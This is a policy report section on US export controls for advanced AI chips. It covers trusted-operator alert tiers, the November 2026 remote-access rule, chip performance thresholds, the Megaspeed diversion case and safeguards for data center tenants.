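### Why trusted status tends to last too long

Removing a trusted company usually takes more work than leaving it alone, because an official has to start the process, gather evidence and defend the decision. The VEU program's voting rules make removal easier than approval, but they help only once someone has brought a case to the committee. The extra work may also explain why OSHA's regional offices left no record of a decision after some deaths, and why customs officials took two years to suspend the air carrier in the C-TPAT audit.

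The facts that justified a company's trusted status can change when it merges, sells factories or takes on new customers. The VEU program required BIS to revoke the status of a company that no longer qualified. Commerce planned to review each member every six months, but those reviews relied heavily on the company's own reports and on intelligence.

Governments find it harder to act on violations by a company they depend on. BIS could withdraw VEU status from Samsung and SK Hynix only because it was ready to give them licenses instead. If it had found a serious violation at one of their plants, cutting off equipment shipments to that plant would have disrupted the supply of memory chips and angered an ally. Expelling a large data center operator would be just as hard, so officials should be ready to stop giving its alerts lower priority as a first step.

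These cases can't show how often trusted companies turn out to be dishonest. They became public because an auditor, a campaign group or a government drew attention to them, while companies that keep their equipment secure get little press coverage. Applied Materials was one of the first five VEUs in 2007, and BIS still listed it in May 2026. Successful thefts may also go unreported, so the real record could be better or worse than the cases suggest. Estimating the failure rate would require BIS to publish how many on-site reviews of VEUs it has carried out and how many found a problem.

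The cases are better evidence about how agencies behave, and they suggest giving trusted status an end date. If an operator's lower alert priority expired every year unless the operator passed a new surprise count of its chips, officials could end it by declining to renew it, without having to prove misconduct. Samsung and SK Hynix have kept investing in China under annual licenses, so large companies will evidently accept permission that lasts a year. Annual renewal of something as minor as alert priority should trouble them much less.

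## What lighter checks on operators mean for their tenants

A location check can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company that is not allowed to buy advanced chips rents 5,000 of them in Malaysia over the internet, the check will still find every chip in the right building. The location system raises no alert, so it makes no difference whether officials read the operator's alerts first or last.

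To stop this, a government has to make operators find out who their customers are. A trusted tier gives operators another reason to do this, since they could lose their status because of a bad tenant. But tenants have to answer the operators' questions, and they may lose service if an operator doesn't like the answers.

### The new rule on remote use

For years the United States allowed Chinese companies to rent chips they could not import. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around shipment controls.

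BIS closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026, with a new section of the export rules, 744.24. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

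An operator has to keep checking its tenants for as long as it has the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, if chips bought to serve Malaysian banks are rented to a Chinese AI company two years later, the owner, operator or anyone else who makes that change needs a license, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

An operator also can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their work over a network as if they were one facility. For example, 400 Nvidia H100 chips in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta would each be well under the limit, but together they would exceed it.

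BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users. BIS considers them a smaller threat than other advanced AI. But a chip that runs a recommender system can usually train a language model too, so an operator relying on the exception has to know both who its tenant is and what the tenant is doing.

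Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions".

### How few chips it takes

A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. The official technical note, as reposted by Gomsa (2026), excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

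The table applies this to Nvidia's published speeds for the H100 and the much newer GB300, counting each of the GB300's graphics processors as one chip.

| | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of operations per second | 1,979 | 15,000 |
| Length of the numbers | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| TPP | 15,832 | 60,000 |
| Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | 758 | 201 |
| Share of a 200,000-chip fleet | 0.38% | 0.10% |

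The H100 figure is consistent with the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules. In January 2026, the bureau gave the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory.

Three full racks of GB300 chips are enough to exceed the limit, and a large operator could easily overlook a customer of that size. An auditor who checked 790 randomly chosen chips in a fleet of 200,000 would very probably check at least one of the 758 H100s that such a customer was using. But the auditor would find that chip in its rack and count it as safe. To discover the problem, the auditor would also have to trace each sampled chip to the customer using it at the time.

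TPP measures computing speed, not the total amount of work. A customer that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon is above 12 million TPP, while one that rents 700 for a year is below it, despite doing far more computing. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as an aggregate for the data center, so small customers may count together. An operator with ten Chinese customers, each using 100 H100s, would be wise to assume that it needs a license.

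### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is accused of diverting some of them to China. It also gave Chinese customers remote access to chips in Southeast Asia, according to The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). The newspaper cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor.

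Smuggling chips to China was illegal throughout, but BIS had long said that remote computing was not an export. The November rule includes claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The statement doesn't give the inspection's result. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement includes no charges against Megaspeed or its staff. Singapore's police found no offense, though they warned Huang and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of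 Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations in Singapore continue.

Megaspeed said in 2025 that it complied with US export rules. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company in June 2025, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department has since allowed. In November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A month later, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there.

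Bloomberg's reporting, as summarized by Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, raises doubts about these checks:

- Nvidia's count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, which it gave to US officials, was 50,000 too low.
- Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.
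- Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia's ban.

None of this proves that chips went to China. The imports don't even show that Nvidia broke its own ban, because Megaspeed could have bought the chips from another company. But they amount to about 1.05 billion TPP, almost 88 times the limit that BIS later set for Chinese customers.

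The undercount is the most useful detail for designing a trusted tier. If 50,000 chips are missing from the list, inspectors can find every chip on it and still know nothing about the missing ones. The audit calculations earlier in this report all assume a complete list, so officials should build it from sales and customs records before they rely on an inspection that finds every listed chip.

Megaspeed was still an Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company. Some of Megaspeed's customers may have taken the label as a sign that the company was in good standing.

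### Questions about ownership and customers

Operators now have strong legal reasons to question their tenants. BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people or companies in Country Group D:5 or Macau. This due diligence requirement is broader than the license requirement. For example, a startup in Singapore with a small Chinese investor may not need a license, but its operator still has to ask about the investor.

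A customer's ultimate parent is not always easy to identify. Suppose a Malaysian company and a Chinese one each own half of a joint venture. It is unclear whether the venture can have two ultimate parents, and BIS did not settle the question in its May 2026 guidance, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. A cautious operator might refuse the venture as a customer rather than pay a lawyer to find out.

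More checks may follow from the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. Latham & Watkins explains in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* that the act would let BIS regulate remote access by foreign users directly. Section 744.24, by contrast, works only through the export or transfer of chips. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) expects that cloud companies will need to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions.

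A trusted tier could make operators more cautious than the law requires. There is no direct evidence of this, because no alert tier exists, but the incentive can be calculated. Suppose an operator's status is worth $400 million, as in the earlier example, and a small tenant brings in $50,000 of profit a year. The operator would do better to refuse the tenant if it thought the yearly chance of losing its status because of that tenant was more than one in 8,000. It would keep a tenant that brought in $20 million of profit a year until the risk reached one in 20.

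The threat of losing trusted status helps keep an operator honest, but it can also make the operator drop small tenants on very weak suspicion while tolerating much more suspicious behavior from large ones. This hurts honest startups. It is also bad for security, because a large tenant can divert more chips or use more computing power. A government could reduce the problem by promising that an operator will keep its status if a tenant deceives it despite proper checks, provided the operator promptly reports the deception.

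Information about tenants may also go to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for customer details in its October 2024 VEU rules and its January 2026 rule on chips for China, so an operator seeking a license under section 744.24 will presumably have to describe its Chinese customers.

If officials agree to examine a trusted operator's chips less often, they may ask for more information about its customers in return. A customer list may reveal a tenant's secret product or new business partner, whereas the timed signals used to track chips reveal almost nothing about tenants. Some tenants would therefore prefer an on-site inspection to having their names disclosed. An operator could limit the disclosure by keeping detailed records itself, giving BIS only total figures by country, and providing names when officials investigate a specific case.

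### Cutting off a tenant on suspicion

Landlords have already cut off Megaspeed without waiting for a court. Its largest landlord had dropped it by November 10, 2026, according to Stanciuc, about two weeks before the US government put it on the Entity List. After the listing, the data center company DayOne told its lenders it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days.

Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts from DayOne. That would be enough for about 9,000 GB300s, assuming two kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment. Any customers using Speedmatrix's chips in those buildings will have to find computing power elsewhere, whether or not they have any connection with China.

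The listing restricts what Megaspeed can buy, but nothing in the reports suggests that it required DayOne to end the lease. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a report republished by The Business Times, that DayOne needed to cut ties with Megaspeed to persuade investors to reconsider its prospects. Malaysia has also advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven US-blacklisted companies, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

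DayOne may well have made the right decision, but the case shows how quickly a tenant can lose its place in a data center over allegations that no court has tested, even when officials disagree. AFP reported that the scandal exposed divisions within the Trump administration (*US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Megaspeed is an extreme example, since most tenants will never be at the center of a criminal investigation. Nobody has published figures on how many ordinary customers have lost service because an operator misunderstood their ownership.

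A tenant could also suffer for its operator's actions. No data center seems to have held VEU status, so there is no case of one losing it. The nearest precedents are fairly reassuring about chips already installed. When BIS withdrew VEU status from foreign chip factories in China in 2025, it licensed shipments to keep the factories running. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said its new guidance did not require "bona fide" data center operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

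If a data center operator lost its trusted status, its tenants would probably keep their current chips but could have trouble getting more. A tenant using 1,000 chips under a contract that promises 5,000 more next year might find that other operators had already sold all their capacity by then. Tenants that expect to grow should ask for the right to leave without a penalty if the operator can't deliver the added chips.

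### When the tenant owns the chips

In colocation data centers, tenants bring their own servers. If officials lower the priority of every alert from a trusted operator's building, they also lower the priority of alerts about tenants that nobody has vetted.

Suppose colocation tenants own 20,000 of the 200,000 chips in the vetted fleet. The operator's chips cause real alerts at the low rate used earlier, one per 10 million chip-weeks, but the tenants' chips cause them at the unvetted rate of one per 100,000 chip-weeks.

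| | Operator's own chips | Colocation tenants' chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmless alerts per week | 180 | 20 |
| Real alerts per week | 0.018 | 0.2 |
| Odds that a given alert is real | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 |

The colocation tenants have a tenth of the chips but cause more than 90 percent of the real alerts. If officials ranked all the alerts together, they would apply the same odds, about 1 to 900, to each one. They would then rank the tenants' alerts far too low and the operator's own alerts too high.

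These figures are invented, and many colocation tenants are large, careful companies that may lose fewer chips than their landlords. These tenants have the opposite problem, because a careless operator or a dishonest neighbor could raise the priority of their alerts. In both cases, officials should base the priority on the chip owner's record as well as the operator's. The January 2025 VEU rules came close to this by making the chip owner apply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's standards also covered the owner's parent companies and subsidiaries.

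After a proven theft, officials should at first stop giving lower priority to alerts from the whole site, because they won't know who helped. If they find that a tenant's own staff removed its servers and forged the paperwork, they have little reason to suspect the other tenants. But if a guard took a bribe, every chip in the building was at risk. Officials should try to find out quickly how the chips left, and go back to giving lower priority to alerts from companies that weren't involved.

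A colocation tenant can also be the victim. If someone steals its servers, the lower priority given to a trusted operator's alerts may delay the official response, but the tenant will usually notice that the servers are missing. Officials could let tenants report missing chips without going through the operator. A report from the chips' owner would be strong evidence of theft and should go to the top of the queue, whatever the operator's status.

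### Customers of large and small clouds

A trusted tier would probably spare some tenants a few interruptions. Suppose a tenant uses 1,000 chips that together raise one harmless alert a week. If officials investigate a tenth of the alerts from vetted fleets and every alert from unvetted ones, the tenant would face about five investigations a year at a vetted operator and 52 at an unvetted one.

Many investigations would involve only reading a repair ticket, and the tenant would never notice. In a bad case, staff might have to shut down an eight-chip server for half a day to read the serial numbers inside. If this happened in all 52 investigations, the tenant would lose about 0.06 percent of its computing time for the year. That loss would hardly matter to a company running many small jobs. But if a company were training one large model on all 1,000 chips, removing a single server could stop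 the whole job until the operator supplied a spare.

Lighter checks therefore usually help tenants only a little. Earlier access to new chips would matter more to most of them, but that comes from a permission tier and doesn't require officials to give alerts lower priority.

Lighter checks on vetted operators may mean higher prices for customers of small clouds. A cloud with 2,000 chips has to spread the cost of lawyers, audits and tracking software over far fewer customers than one with 200,000. If officials also investigate its alerts more often, some customers will move to a larger company even if the small one is honest. This is a prediction, but operators outside the United States are already under more pressure. Nvidia plans to require tracking software from foreign neoclouds, and landlords in Southeast Asia have begun to examine neocloud tenants more closely.

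A government could reduce this disadvantage by letting small operators earn trusted status cheaply. Two inspectors could probably count all 2,000 chips in a few days, and a full count would be much better evidence than a sample from a huge fleet. The tier should have no minimum fleet size, and the government could pay for the first count, which would cost far less than years of investigating harmless alerts.

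### Safeguards for tenants

Three kinds of safeguard would protect tenants without weakening the checks much.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records for each tenant | Blame or trust that belongs to another company | A small tenant produces little evidence |
| Notice and appeal | Mistakes about ownership or missing chips | A warning could help a guilty tenant |
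| Wind-down period | Sudden loss of service | A barred customer may keep computing |

Separate records would help most, because officials need them as well. For every alert, the log should show who owned the chip, who ran the building and who was using the chip at that moment. A cloud provider may assign a chip to several customers in a day, so the operator would have to keep a history of assignments, preferably one that it could not alter later. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This would make it easier to check compliance with the 12 million TPP limit, and if BIS refused a license, the operator could shut down that part without affecting other customers.

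If a tenant with 1,000 chips triggers one alert a week, it would take nearly 58 years to produce the 3,000 harmless alerts needed to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is real. Small colocation tenants that want their alerts given lower priority should therefore be able to request a full count of their chips.

How much notice a tenant should get depends on what officials suspect. If the tenant's chips may be missing, officials should first tell the operator to stop hardware from leaving the building, then count the chips, and only then inform the tenant, because an earlier warning would give a thief time to borrow replacements. If the doubt is about who owns the tenant, the operator can ask for documents before cutting off service, since a few more days of computing would rarely do serious harm. Ten working days would be enough for most honest companies to produce a shareholder register.

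Tenants also need someone to appeal to. C-TPAT lets a member appeal when it loses its benefits, but doesn't give that right to the customers who depend on the member. An alert tier could let a tenant challenge its own record, for instance by showing that officials had confused it with a similarly named company. Officials should still be able to check chips while the appeal is pending.

US rules already include wind-down periods. Data centers with Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license, and the chip factories that lost VEU status had 120. Whether 90 days is long enough depends partly on how much data a tenant has to move. Copying ten petabytes would take about 93 days over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and just over nine days over a 100-gigabit one. For many tenants, finding other chips to rent would take longer than moving the data.

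An innocent tenant of a failed operator should get the full period, but a customer that lied about its ownership should not, because every extra day gives it more of the computing power the rule is meant to deny it.

Colocation tenants also have to take their chips with them when they leave. Since November 2026, for example, a company without an American headquarters or parent has generally needed a license to move advanced chips from Malaysia to Thailand. An evicted tenant with 90 days to leave could therefore lack permission to move its chips to another data center.

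Evictions are also risky for enforcement. If a tenant the size of Speedmatrix moved out, thousands of chips could stop responding within a few weeks for the same legitimate reason, which would be very good cover for smuggling. Officials should count the chips by serial number before they leave and again when they arrive, and should not give their alerts lower priority until the second count is complete.
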